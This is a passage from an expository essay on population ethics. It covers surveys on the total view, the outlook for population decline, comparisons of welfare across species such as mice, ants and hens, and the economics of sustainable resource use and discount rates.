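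This counts against the claim that neutrality and the asymmetry are common sense, as does an earlier survey by Spears about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Only 15% of respondents thought the child's suffering would be relevant to the decision but its happiness would not. However, Stijn Bruers, who reviewed the work of Caviola and colleagues for The Unjournal, which evaluates research, has only weak confidence in their finding. He gives this rating because people's answers may change with the options they are given.

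People give suffering more weight than happiness when they judge a whole population. Even when Caviola and colleagues told participants that the two were equally intense, they wanted an average of about 62% of people to be happy before they thought the population worth having. But the most common answer was 51%, so a large group weighed the two equally.

Participants also cared about both totals and averages. Most preferred 4,000 people at 60 to 6,000 at 40, although the totals are the same. They tended to choose 100,000 people at 90 over 1,000 at 100, as the total view recommends, but they tended to choose 1,000 people at 100 over a billion at 50. Asking people to think carefully moved their answers towards the total view. When another group named the ideal size for a happy civilisation with several Earth-like planets and no shortages, the median answer was 1.5 million.

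Some of these answers probably reflect confusion or worries about crowding. In the experiment with equal totals, only 47% of participants recognised that the totals were equal, though those who calculated correctly had similar preferences. The surveys can't show which theory is true, but they suggest that the public may not support the very large populations that the total view can favour, or share its opponents' indifference to creating happy people.

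### Whether the population should fall

The number of people may start to fall this century even if no one plans it. The United Nations (2024) expects it to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then slip to 10.2 billion by 2100. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), an analysis by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, suggests the population could peak sooner, at 8.9 billion by 2053.

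The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso think long-run population decline should worry us. In a review of their book "After the Spike" (2025), Morris quotes its three main claims: that no future is more likely than long-run decline, that a stable population would be better overall, and that nobody yet knows how to achieve one.

American couples now have about 1.6 children, as Karpf notes in another review. If that became the permanent world average, each generation would be about four-fifths the size of the one before. A generation of ten billion would shrink to about one billion after ten generations. Including the first ten billion, only about 50 billion people would ever live from then on, a tiny fraction of Thornley's 100 trillion. On the total view, permanent decline would therefore be almost as great a loss as extinction.

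Spears and Geruso also think people would live less well in a smaller population. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of *After the Spike*, they argue that large populations have helped to drive progress, and that rapid depopulation would be bad for the environment as well as for society. The idea that large populations drive progress is close to Simon's view of innovation. It is plausible for the past two centuries, but educating the many people who never get a chance to do research might also produce more ideas without extra births.

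The forecast depends on the strong assumption that fertility will stay below replacement level indefinitely. Crooked Timber's *A book review from Inside Story* (2025) observes that the population must eventually fall to zero if it does. But nobody can predict birth rates centuries ahead, and groups that go on having large families will make up a growing share of the population. One reviewer quoted by Book Marks finds the book convincing but thinks it exaggerates how immediate the problem is. The UN projects that the world will still have two billion more people in 2100 than it had in 2024.

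Dasgupta has argued for a smaller population. His main reason is that people already use nature faster than it can renew itself, so fewer people could live better for longer. He also thinks couples have more children than is good for everyone, because other people bear part of the burden and families copy the family sizes around them. Each couple might prefer a smaller family if others had smaller ones too. Many women want to avoid pregnancy but lack modern contraception, so some of the reduction he favours would give people more control over their lives.

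Dasgupta also gives less weight to the welfare of possible people than to that of people who already exist. Suppose that, in the model with fixed resources, a newcomer's welfare counts half as much as an existing person's. Adding the newcomer still reduces the others' combined welfare by one unit, so adding them is worthwhile only if their own welfare is above 2. The population should then stop growing when consumption falls to 7.4 times c₀, the same point as with a critical level of 1.

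Dasgupta focuses mainly on the pressure on nature now, while "After the Spike" focuses mainly on what happens after the population peaks, so both could be right about the facts that matter most to their arguments. The population could fall to a few billion and then stay there. Someone who wants the largest total over all time might welcome this, since four billion people in each of ten thousand generations make forty trillion lives, while ten billion in each of a thousand generations make ten trillion.

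## Comparing welfare across species and choosing between them

A planner who wants to maximise the total welfare of all sentient beings has to decide how many people, pigs, mice and ants there should be. Each species uses food and land that another could use, so the planner needs a way to compare a mouse's pleasure with a person's. The Irish economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed one in 1877.

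### Edgeworth's weights

Edgeworth wanted to turn utilitarianism into an exact science. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, sets out his formula for the pleasure of a being s:

k(s) × [f(y(s)) − f(β(s))].

Here y(s) is the stimulus the being receives, which depends on things like food and wealth, and β(s) is the level at which it starts to feel pleasure. The function f is shaped so that each extra unit of stimulus adds less pleasure. The weight k(s) is the being's capacity for pleasure, which Edgeworth thought depended on its place in the "order of evolution". He denied that Mr. Pongo, a famous gorilla of the time, should count for as much as a person.

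In a fixed group, equal shares produce the largest total if everyone has the same capacity and threshold, but those with more capacity should get more if capacities differ. Edgeworth also saw that the answer can change when the planner chooses who will exist. He thought a hundred philosophers would be happier in total than a hundred capuchin monkeys, but that the food for a hundred healthy monkeys might not feed twenty philosophers. The philosophers would then produce more total happiness only if each were more than five times as happy as a monkey.

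Edgeworth applied the same reasoning to people, and used supposed differences in capacity to defend the privileges of men and the upper classes. Baccini argues that ranking species first made it look natural to rank humans too. Edgeworth had no measurements of anyone's capacity, and he gave the highest rank to people much like himself. This is a good reason to ask what evidence supports any modern set of weights, though it doesn't show that a gorilla can feel as much as a person.

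### Estimating welfare ranges

*Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer, 2023) gives estimates for eleven farmed species. Fischer's team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, assumed hedonism and that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them. Under hedonism, an animal's welfare range depends on how intense its pleasures and pains can be. The team expressed each range as a fraction of the human range, taking the average welfare of a person in full health as the top of the human scale.

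Nobody can measure the intensity of a pig's pain directly, so the team began with theories about what pleasure and pain are for. Pleasure and pain may signal how good or bad something is for an animal, help it choose between very different options, or help it learn. On any of these theories, animals with richer emotions or more complex decisions might feel pleasure and pain over a wider range of intensities. The team searched the scientific literature for more than ninety traits that could be signs of this, such as parental care and the ability to stop a learned response and switch to another.

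They built several models to turn the traits into welfare ranges. They left out several, including one that critics might think biased towards animals and one that was missing too much data, and combined the rest by computer simulation. They then allowed for the possibility that some animals experience time faster than people do and that a species feels nothing. The table gives the results as percentages of the human range.

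| Species | Median estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 51.5% | 0.5% to 103% |
| Chickens | 33.2% | 0.2% to 87% |
| Octopuses | 21.3% | 0.4% to 147% |
| Carp | 8.9% | 0% to 57% |
| Bees | 7.1% | 0% to 46% |
| Salmon | 5.6% | 0% to 51% |
| Crayfish | 3.8% | 0% to 49% |
| Shrimp | 3.1% | 0% to 115% |
| Crabs | 2.3% | 0% to 41% |
| Black soldier flies | 1.3% | 0% to 20% |
| Silkworms | 0.2% | 0% to 7% |

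The estimates are highly uncertain. A pig's welfare range might be half a per cent of a human's or slightly wider than a human's, and Fischer calls the figures placeholders. The estimates also give bees wider ranges than salmon, which his team found implausible but had no principled way to correct. The team scored each trait as present or absent, although many come in degrees, and lowered an animal's score when research on a trait was missing. Salmon may therefore score below pigs partly because fewer scientists have studied them.

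The chickens' median of about a third doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. Lifespans differ, so an animal with half the human range that lives for ten years has a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity of a person who lives for eighty. A wide range also doesn't make a life good, since a caged hen may spend most of her life near the bottom of her range.

The estimates can still help with practical decisions. In the invented region with two million caged hens, moving them to barns costs $10 million a year. Suppose a caged hen's welfare is halfway from zero to the worst a hen can experience, and a barn hen's is a quarter of the way. If welfare ranges extend equally far above and below zero, the median estimate implies that each hen gains the equivalent of 0.083 years of healthy human life every year. The barns then cost about $60 per healthy year. Bednets cost about $80 per healthy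 year if each person they save lives for another fifty years. But on the 5th-percentile estimate, the barns cost $10,000 per healthy year, far more than bednets. A planner who maximises expected welfare would use an average over all the possible ranges, which is probably much closer to the median than to the 5th-percentile estimate.

Critics can also reject hedonism. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare even if they are not all of it, so a different theory would probably change the gap between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten. Someone who thinks a good life is almost entirely knowledge and achievement has no reason to accept this limit.

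### Counting neurons

Weighting species by neuron count would be much simpler. A mouse would then count for about 1/1,200 as much as a person and a shrimp for about a millionth, which is about 30,000 times lower than Fischer's median for shrimp.

Neurons do many things besides producing feelings, so the number of neurons an animal has may not reflect how much it can feel, though comparing welfare this way fits the common intuition that a tiny brain can't hold much joy or misery. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but most of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and few people would conclude that elephants feel three times as much. Rethink Priorities is sceptical of using neuron counts alone. Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, points out that the method assumes the same relationship between neurons and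 feeling in every species, which nobody has established.

Weighting welfare by neuron count doesn't guarantee that humans outweigh other animals either. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) cites an estimate that Earth has between 10²³ and 10²⁴ neurons, most of them in fish, small arthropods such as insects, and nematodes (microscopic worms). Eight billion people have about 7 × 10²⁰ neurons, less than 1% of the total.

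### Two otters and a plate of crayfish

Browning uses two otters she once worked with, Paddy and Sneezy, to explain the basic difficulty. Suppose each gets some yabbies, a kind of Australian crayfish, and a scientist combines each otter's calls and heart rate into a score. Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy 100. The scientist can't tell from these scores whether Paddy is enjoying the yabbies twice as much, or both are enjoying them equally and Sneezy shows it less.

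One could assume that both otters have the same capacity for pleasure. If Paddy's scores run from 15 in her least favourite conditions to 350 in her favourite, and Sneezy's run from 2 to 180, both are a little over halfway up their own scales and enjoying the meal about equally. Or one could assume that a given score always reflects the same amount of pleasure, in which case Paddy is enjoying it twice as much. Similar brains and a shared evolutionary history can support either assumption, depending on whether they are taken as evidence that animals have similar feelings or that they show their feelings in similar ways. If several independent measures all show Paddy reacting more strongly, she probably feels more.

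Such evidence is much weaker for comparing distantly related species. Urinating in an unfamiliar place is a sign of fear in rats, but mice do it to mark territory. Prey animals often stay quiet when in pain, because noise would reveal their weakness to predators. Browning imagines a zoo manager who can afford either logs for ten lungfish or a heated rock for a lion, and finds no objective standard for converting one benefit into the other.

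Philosophers also disagree about whether to assume that some species can have more welfare than others. According to Faria (2024), in *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, the prevailing view is that animals with greater cognitive or emotional abilities can have more welfare. Višak (2022) rejects this view and argues that all species with welfare have the same capacity for it. That would mean a flourishing lungfish is as well off as a flourishing lion.

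Browning advises seeking only as much precision as a decision requires. A planner may not need to know exactly how much weight to give an animal's welfare to see that the worst cages should be eliminated. Deciding which species should fill the planet is much harder, because an error in the weights could lead the planner to replace one species with another.

### Why one species gets everything

Suppose the planner can use a fixed quantity of resources R each year. Species i has n(i) members, and each of them uses r(i) and has welfare w(i) per year. The planner wants to make

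n(1)w(1) + n(2)w(2) + …

as large as possible, subject to the limit

n(1)r(1) + n(2)r(2) + … ≤ R.

Let x(i) = n(i)r(i) be the resources that go to species i. The total is then

x(1) × w(1)/r(1) + x(2) × w(2)/r(2) + ….

Each unit of resources given to species i therefore yields w(i)/r(i), which O'Brien (2024), in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, calls the species' efficiency of welfare production. If w and r don't change as a species becomes more numerous, moving a unit from a less efficient species to the most efficient one always raises total welfare. The planner should therefore give the most efficient species all the resources, even if it is only 1% more efficient than the next.

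Edgeworth's fixed group doesn't have this problem, because a mouse that has eaten gets little from a second meal. But a planner who can create new beings can always create another hungry mouse and give it the second meal.

Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets far more from every resource than anyone else. If an apple gives a person one unit of pleasure and the monster a hundred, and the monster never gets full, maximising the total means giving it all the apples. Parfit thought it impossible to imagine a being millions of times happier than a very happy person. But a group of creatures can take the monster's place. If a hundred small creatures share an apple and each gets one unit of pleasure, their claim to it is as strong as the monster's.

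### Six hundred mice

O'Brien uses the mouse as an example of an efficient small animal. A person eats about 1.8 kilograms of food a day and a mouse about 3 grams, so one person's food would feed 600 mice. If a person gets 100 times as much pleasure from a meal as a mouse does, the 600 mice together still get six times as much pleasure as the person from the same food.

O'Brien thinks a wider gap than that is implausible. He assumes, based on Fischer's figures for pigs and chickens, that a mouse's welfare range is a quarter of a human's. The table shows how much the result depends on this weight, assuming that mice and people are equally high up their own ranges.

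| Weight of a mouse's experience (human = 1) | Reason for the weight | Welfare per unit of food (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | O'Brien's assumed welfare range | 150 |
| 1/100 | His low figure for a meal | 6 |
| 1/600 | Break-even point | 1 |
| About 1/1,200 | Neuron count | 0.5 |

The mouse's short life doesn't change these ratios. If a mouse lives for two years and a person for eighty, the mouse's lifetime welfare is only 1/160 of the person's, using O'Brien's weight. But the food for one human lifetime would support 24,000 mice, 600 at a time, and together they would have 150 times the person's welfare.

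If neuron counts are the right measure, people are about twice as efficient as mice. Food is also only one of the resources involved, since people need houses and hospitals, and captive mice need warmth, cleaning and someone to look after them. The calculation therefore shows that people have no guaranteed advantage, but not that mice are more efficient. O'Brien offers mice only as an illustration, and some other small animal might do better.

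Defenders of the total view often say that a vast human population with barely good lives couldn't exist in practice. O'Brien cites a survey of 65 estimates of how many people the Earth can support, most of them between 8 and 16 billion and only one as high as a trillion. He argues that this defence is much weaker for animals. Farms already raise hundreds of billions of crustaceans a year, and one laying hen eats as much as 30 to 50 mice. It is also easier and far less objectionable to control breeding in mice than in people.

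### Mouse world and human world

If mice are the most efficient species, the best world on O'Brien's assumptions has as many happy, domesticated mice as possible. It has only enough people to look after the mice, and perhaps none if machines can do that. He calls this "mouse world". Each life contains little welfare, and nobody listens to music or does philosophy. There are few other species and hardly any wild animals.

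O'Brien doesn't expect anyone to convert the whole planet. But a year's food for a mouse costs about £7, so a utilitarian could keep a colony of happy mice at home, which might do more good than many ordinary charities. He finds it implausible that anyone has a moral reason to do this on balance. A committed utilitarian could reply that keeping mice happy sounds silly mainly because we aren't used to caring about them. That reply is fair for a small colony but much less convincing when the mice replace nearly everyone else.

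O'Brien then supposes that distinctively human activities, such as philosophy and listening to great music, contribute so much to welfare that humans are the most efficient species. On this assumption, the planner should create "human world", with as many people as possible living rich lives. This is far more attractive than mouse world, but it too has little room for other species. There would be no farm animals, because growing plants for people to eat uses fewer resources. People would also replace wilderness, since even wild animals with good lives would be an inefficient use of land.

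Someone who wants to maximise only human welfare avoids mouse world, but would have much the same reason to create human world. They would keep only the wild places that people needed or loved, and would have reason to clear any other forest if the land could house more people.

### Ants and microbes

Sebo considers a choice between a population of humans and a population of ants, where the ants would have more pleasure in total. Utilitarianism favours the ants, other things being equal, and he calls this the "rebugnant conclusion", after the "repugnant conclusion" about human populations. He accepts it in theory because he thinks rejecting it would mean giving up more plausible ideas. He also thinks we should expect self-interest and a poor grasp of large numbers to make it seem wrong even if it is right.

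Dearnaley's calculation shows that ants can still far outweigh humans in total even when each ant's welfare is discounted. There are about 20 quadrillion ants. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and an ant's has about 10⁸. If weight follows the logarithm of the number of synapses, a human counts for 14 and an ant for 8.

| Weighting | Ants that equal one person | Ants' total weight relative to humanity's |
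|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 2.5 million |
| Logarithm of synapses | 1.75 | 1.4 million |
| In proportion to synapses | 1 million | 2.5 |

Dearnaley borrowed the logarithm from research on artificial neural networks, where each doubling in size brings a similar improvement in performance. Nobody has shown that the intensity of feelings grows this way. But even if moral weight is proportional to the number of synapses, ants together outweigh humanity. The resources that support one person could support roughly ten million ants, which would together have about ten times that person's weight.

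These figures assume that ants feel something. Sebo also considers creatures that very probably feel nothing, such as microbes. If there are enough of them, even an astronomically small chance that they can feel gives them more expected welfare than humanity. He calls this "Pascal's bugging". Anyone who refuses to stake everything on tiny chances of vast rewards can reject it for the same reason. That objection is weaker for insects, because Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for giving the invertebrate species it assessed less than a 1% chance of being able to feel, and people take much smaller risks seriously.

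Small animals could also change how a utilitarian judges climate change. Sebo notes that warmer climates tend to favour smaller animals, so a hotter world might contain more animals and, if their lives are good, more welfare in total. Warming could still be bad overall if it made human extinction more likely, since people might one day spread good lives beyond the Earth. But on this reasoning, the harm to people today is a minor part of the case against climate change, which many would find almost as hard to accept as the repugnant conclusion.

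### Higher pleasures and critical levels

Mill thought some pleasures were better in kind than others, and that no quantity of the lower ones could make up for losing the higher. On the strongest version of this view, a single human life that includes higher pleasures, such as listening to Mozart, is better than any number of happy lives without them. This version rules out mouse world but seems just as extreme. A more moderate version multiplies the value of higher pleasures by a finite amount. With O'Brien's weight of a quarter, mice would still be 15 times as efficient as people if the value of a mouse's life were cut tenfold, so the multiplier would have to be very large to rule out mouse world.

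Appealing to higher pleasures may not favour humans for long either. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) point out that if reason and a sense of beauty put people above other animals, future AI systems with more of both might rank above people. They quote Sebo's prediction that the best future population will probably consist of far more beings much smaller than us, or of fewer beings much larger than us, such as massive AI systems. A planner who appeals to sophistication to avoid favouring ants over humans may end up favouring a utility monster, a being that gains so much welfare from resources that maximising the total means giving it nearly everything.

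Williamson (2021), in *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism*, argues that critical-level views face serious problems whether they apply the same level to every species or a separate level to each. Such a view might seem to exclude mice more neatly, since even a very happy mouse may fall below the level.

Suppose an excellent human life has a welfare of 100 and the best possible mouse life has 0.6. If the level is 10 for everyone, each blissful mouse lowers the score by 9.4, and a person who lives in torment at −100 lowers it by 110. Creating twelve blissful mice would then be worse than creating one tormented person. Setting each species' level at a tenth of the welfare of its best possible life avoids this, but it takes the same percentage off the value of an excellent human life and an excellent mouse life, so mice keep their advantage. It also means that a life with a welfare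 of 0.6 adds value if a mouse lives it but subtracts value if a person does.

### Diminishing returns and dependence on other species

The argument for a single species assumes that its efficiency stays constant as it grows. This probably isn't true. The best places to keep mice would run out, some hillsides can feed goats but not grow grain, and the sea is useless to mice. Suppose that a species' total welfare rises with the square root of the resources it gets, so that the planner maximises

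6√x(mice) + √x(people).

Total welfare is highest when mice get 36 times as many resources as people, or about 97% of everything. With diminishing returns, the outcome with the most welfare therefore still includes some people, but not many. A planner who gave people a larger share because they thought a varied world was better would be valuing something besides welfare.

Mice would also depend on other species. Someone has to grow their grain, and crops need healthy soil and often pollinators. Suppose half of all resources had to go to the people and other creatures who kept the mice alive, and these produced welfare as efficiently as people do now. The average yield would fall from 6 to 3.5 times the human level, so the planner would still choose the mice. Their dependence on other species would justify keeping only as many of each as the mice need.

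### Whether small animals would have good lives

A stronger practical objection is that the creatures might suffer. Sebo notes that insects and many other small animals have many young, most of which die early, so creating more of them could easily create more misery than happiness. O'Brien replies that keepers could control how captive animals breed and choose mammals, whose needs we understand better. He admits that factory farms can hold so many animals partly because they neglect the animals' welfare.

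Suppose keepers have a probability p of giving mice good lives, and that failure would make those lives as bad as success would have made them good. On O'Brien's low estimate, the expected yield is 6(2p − 1) times the human level, so it exceeds the human level only if p is above about 58%. It would be hard to be even that confident about insects. This is a good reason not to breed them now, but as Sebo points out, people may learn how to give small animals good lives.

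### Weighting by resource use

Dearnaley considers the more drastic remedy of weighting each animal in proportion to the resources it needs. If an ant needs a ten-millionth of what a person needs, it counts for a ten-millionth as much. Every flourishing species then produces the same weighted welfare from the same resources, so the planner has no reason to replace people with ants.

But the planner has no reason to keep people either, because every mixture of equally flourishing species has the same total, including mixtures without humans. The weights would also depend on technology. If a new feed halved the resources a mouse needed, its pain would matter half as much. Dearnaley admits that the weighting is a "fudge factor", chosen to get the desired result. It is not a plausible account of how much pain matters, though it might still be a sensible safeguard in a machine's instructions.

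### The argument about putting humans first

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong examine three recent books whose principles seem to threaten humanity's priority. They ask us to suppose that we owe a creature concern in proportion to how much pleasure and pain it can feel, and that the average insect can feel at least a millionth as much as a person. The world's insects, which number about 10¹⁹, would then count for at least 10¹³ people, over a thousand times the human population.

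In "The Edge of Sentience", Jonathan Birch argues for proportionate precautions to protect any creature that has a realistic chance of being sentient, and would let panels of citizens decide what is proportionate. In a review, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that human panels will favour humans. If there were only a 10% chance that insects could feel a millionth as much as people, a panel that represented every species fairly would have about a hundred members for insects for every one for humans. In "Animals, Robots, Gods", the anthropologist Webb Keane emphasises how differently cultures treat animals and machines. The reviewers answer that a culture can suit its own members and still be terrible for the animals it affects.

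Sebo's book, "The Moral Circle", suggests that people may one day have a duty to devote most of their resources to other beings. For now, he recommends policies that help both humans and animals, such as ending factory farming. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think this may be too mild given his principles, and compare it to advising a slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less. They ask whether he would save a stranger or ten million ants from a runaway trolley. They do not say whether readers should accept such radical conclusions or reject the principles that lead to them.

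The large number of ants doesn't settle the trolley case, because the answer also depends on how much weight each ant gets and how long it would have lived. If weight is proportional to synapses, ten million ants count for as much as ten people. If the ants would have lived for another year and the stranger for another forty, the stranger loses four times as much as all the ants combined. With logarithmic weights, the ants lose over a hundred thousand times as much as the stranger. Someone could therefore save the stranger without denying that ants matter or that numbers count, but would need a reason to prefer weights proportional to synapses.

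Comparisons between species can also be useful without leading to mouse world. Rethink Priorities points out that real decisions are mostly about whether to improve animals' lives or breed fewer of them, and seldom about whether to create animals instead of people. Someone who agrees with Narveson that creating happy lives is not in itself an improvement can use welfare ranges to help caged hens and still see no reason to fill the world with mice. Someone who wants the largest possible total over all time can't take this position, because most of that total would come from creating new lives.

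## Whether maximising welfare makes resource use sustainable

The planner who chose between mice and people had the same quantity of resources every year. Real economies also draw on stocks such as oil, phosphate rock and old forests, and later generations can't use what earlier ones have used up. Economists call a way of living sustainable if it leaves later generations able to live at least as well. Whether a plan that maximises total welfare does this depends on how much weight it gives to later welfare and on whether people can replace the resources they consume.

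### A stock with no substitute

Suppose a constant population lives on a fixed stock S of food that keeps for ever but that nobody can grow or replace. Consumption in year t is c(t), and welfare is its logarithm, ln c(t), as in the model of the best population. If the planner has a rate of pure time preference d, welfare in year t enters the total as

e^(−dt) × ln c(t).

An extra unit of food in year t then adds e^(−dt)/c(t) to the total. In the best plan this amount is the same in every year, because otherwise the planner could do better by moving a unit from one year to another. It follows that

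c(t) = c(0) × e^(−dt).

Each year people eat a fraction d of whatever remains, so consumption falls at the same rate as the stock.

| Pure time preference (a year) | Share of the stock eaten in the first year | Consumption after 100 years (first year = 100%) | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 2% | 14% | 0.005% |

If life stops being worth living at a twentieth of the first year's consumption, a planner with a discount rate of 1% brings people to that point after 300 years.

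If a planner has no pure time preference and knows the end date, the best plan divides the food equally between the years. Without an end date, the same planner has no best plan, because an equal share for infinitely many years is zero, and any unequal plan can be improved by moving food from a well-fed year to a hungrier one.

If humanity risks extinction, the planner has a best plan again. With a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, it is the plan in the first row of the table. On the total view, a planner who can also choose the number of generations should let each one consume about 2.7 times the level at which life is just worth living, and have no more people once the food is gone. The arithmetic is the same as for the best population with limited resources. Few people would call this plan sustainable, even though everyone in it would have a life worth living.

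### Replacing resources with capital

People can often replace a resource with something they make, as when insulation reduces the need for heating oil. In 1974 Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, and separately Robert Solow, studied an economy that uses both a finite resource and produced capital, such as machines and buildings. In *Characterizing the Sustainability Problem in an Exhaustible Resource Model*, Mitra describes the sustainability problem as the question of whether such an economy can keep consumption above some fixed positive level for ever.

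In the simplest version, K is capital, R is the amount of the resource used in a year, and output is

Y = K^a × R^b.

A 1% increase in capital raises output by a%, and a 1% increase in resource use raises it by b%. People either consume output or add it to the stock of capital. The economy can't produce anything without the resource, but enough capital can make up for using very little of it. Hamilton (1995) notes that Solow's proof that constant consumption is possible requires a to be larger than b.

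An invented economy shows why. Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.1, and output starts at 100 units a year. The resource's rent, the income its owners earn from it, is 10% of output. If people invest exactly that amount, they add 10 units of capital a year and consume the other 90.

| Year | Capital | Resource use that year | Output | Consumption | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 10% |
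| 30 | 600 | 12.5 | 100 | 90 | 5% |
| 60 | 900 | 3.7 | 100 | 90 | 3.3% |
| 270 | 3,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 1% |

Each doubling of capital lets people cut resource use to an eighth without losing output. Over all future time they use only 1,500 units, fifteen times the first year's amount. If a and b were equal, doubling capital would only halve resource use. Yearly use would then add up to more than any finite stock.

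Investing all the rent is called Hartwick's rule, after the economist John Hartwick. According to Asheim, Buchholz and Withagen (2002), Hartwick showed in 1977 that consumption stays constant if the total value of net investment is zero, counting depletion of the resource as negative investment. His result also requires efficient extraction, which means the resource's price rises at a rate equal to the return on capital.

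An economy can follow the Hartwick rule and still be unsustainable. Martinet (2005), in *The Hartwick rule and the characterization of constant consumption paths*, argues that the rule describes constant consumption but is a poor test of sustainability. Suppose the invented economy has only 1,000 units of the resource. If people still consume 90 and invest 10 each year, they follow the rule every year but run out of the resource after 22 years. They could have consumed 86 a year for ever. A government that checked only whether it was investing its oil revenue would not notice that consumption was too high to last.

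The result also relies on capital that never wears out. Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) find that a constant rate of decay undermines constant consumption. In the example, if machines lost 5% of their value each year, maintaining 3,000 units of capital would take 150 units a year, more than total output. Technical progress can offset this, but then sustainability depends on new ideas as well as saving.

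### Why a planner who discounts may let consumption fall

Constant consumption may be possible without being what the planner chooses. In the best plan, consumption grows at the rate

(return on capital − d)/h,

where h measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If h is 1, as with logarithmic welfare, a 1% rise in consumption makes a further unit worth 1% less.

Benchekroun and Withagen, in *The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, solve the model exactly for any starting stocks of capital and the resource. Without technical progress, the return on capital falls towards zero because each machine has less of the resource to work with. Once the return drops below the discount rate d, the planner prefers consumption now to the slightly larger amount that saving would provide later. Consumption then declines towards zero, even though the economy could have sustained a decent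 level.

Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1974 that technical progress can prevent this decline. If progress raises the output from given inputs by more than b × d a year, consumption eventually grows in the discounted optimum. In the example, with d at 1%, progress of just over 0.1% a year is enough. Progress was much faster than that over the past century, though nobody knows whether it will continue for thousands of years. The model also makes the much bigger assumption that production can continue with ever smaller amounts of the resource.

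A planner with no pure time preference makes the opposite choice. The return on capital stays above zero, so in any best plan consumption rises for ever and the first generation is the poorest. In the example without progress, a best plan exists only if h is above 4.5, far higher than most economists think plausible. Otherwise the planner can always do better by asking the early generations to save more. So if capital can replace resources, counting everyone's welfare equally threatens the present generation more than later ones, as Mogensen's saving rate of 97% also suggests.

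### The Ramsey rule

Governments seldom solve such models. They compare costs and benefits in different years with a discount rate, which economists often derive from the Ramsey rule:

r = d + h·g.

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. An extra pound next year counts for d% less because it comes later, and h × g% less because its recipients will be richer. In the fixed-stock example with d at 1%, consumption falls by 1% a year and h is 1, so r is 1% − 1% = 0, which makes sense because stored food earns no return.

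The best-known dispute about these numbers began with Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government. Stern set d at 0.1% to allow for the chance of extinction and otherwise rejected pure time preference, for much the same ethical reasons as Ramsey. The American economist William Nordhaus replied that the discount rate should match the returns people earn in markets. Lang (2026), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, calls Stern's approach normative and Nordhaus's positive, and notes that the best carbon price depends heavily on d.

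The table compares their figures with Britain's official ones. The last column shows the value today of one million pounds or dollars a hundred years from now.

| | d | h | g | Other adjustments | r | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | None | 1.4% | 249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | None | 5.5% | 4,700 |
| UK guidance, early 2026 | 0.5% | 1 | 2% | +1% | 3.5%, then falling | 51,000 |
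| Freeman and Groom's proposal | 0.5% | 1.25 | 1.5% | About +0.6% | 3%, then falling | 78,000 |

At Stern's rate, damage a century away counts more than fifty times as much as it does at Nordhaus's. About two-thirds of the gap between their rates comes from h and g, although much of the argument was about d. A planner who used Stern's d with Nordhaus's h and g would still have a rate of 4.1%. That planner would give future people's welfare almost full weight but spend little on them, because they would probably be rich. If climate change or the loss of natural resources made them poorer than people today, g would be negative and the same rule could give a discount rate below zero.

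Many climate models also depart from maximising total welfare by giving unequal weight to the welfare of people alive at the same time. They use Negishi weights, which count the welfare of people in rich countries more and so cancel the greater value of money to the poor. Lang finds that using equal weights instead in the RICE climate model raises the best worldwide carbon price in 2025 by about 15%, mainly because Africa suffers most from warming and has the fastest population growth.

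### What governments use

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* put the British discount rate at 3.5% in February 2026. In June, Freeman and Groom's independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) recommended 3%. Their version of the Ramsey rule gives 2.375%, from which they subtract half a percentage point because rare economic disasters make saving more valuable. They round this up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, foreign guidance and a survey, then add one percentage point because most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well. The Treasury has since said it will adopt 3%, as the broadcaster WDEZ reported.

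Freeman and Groom would lower the discount rate to 2.5% after 30 years and 2.25% after 75, because growth in the distant future is so uncertain. For projects that protect society from severe disasters, such as preparing for pandemics, they recommend only 1.5%, falling to 0.75%. At these lower rates, £1 million in a hundred years is worth about £339,000 today. These projects help most when people are poorest, which is a good reason to value them more highly even without any special concern for the distant future.

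The British discount rate still includes pure time preference of 0.5% a year, which reduces the weight of a person's welfare by about 39% over a century. Freeman and Groom would keep it but want officials to also publish undiscounted figures, so that people can debate fairness between generations openly. They would drop standard rates beyond 125 years, because small errors grow too large. Official discount rates are therefore of little use for the periods that matter most to longtermists.

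In 2023 the Biden administration replaced discount rates of 3% and 7% for regulations with a single rate of 2%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The Trump administration restored the earlier guidance in February 2025. Two months later, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) brought back the 1992 guidance on federal programmes. A million dollars received in a century is worth $138,000 today at a discount rate of 2%, and about $1,150 at 7%.

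Experts agree on the discount rate more than these swings suggest. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed over 200 of them about the rate for risk-free projects in *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The median answer was 2%, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable. But most of them didn't follow the simple Ramsey rule, so they may have had different reasons for accepting the same rate.

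### Treating infinitely many generations equally

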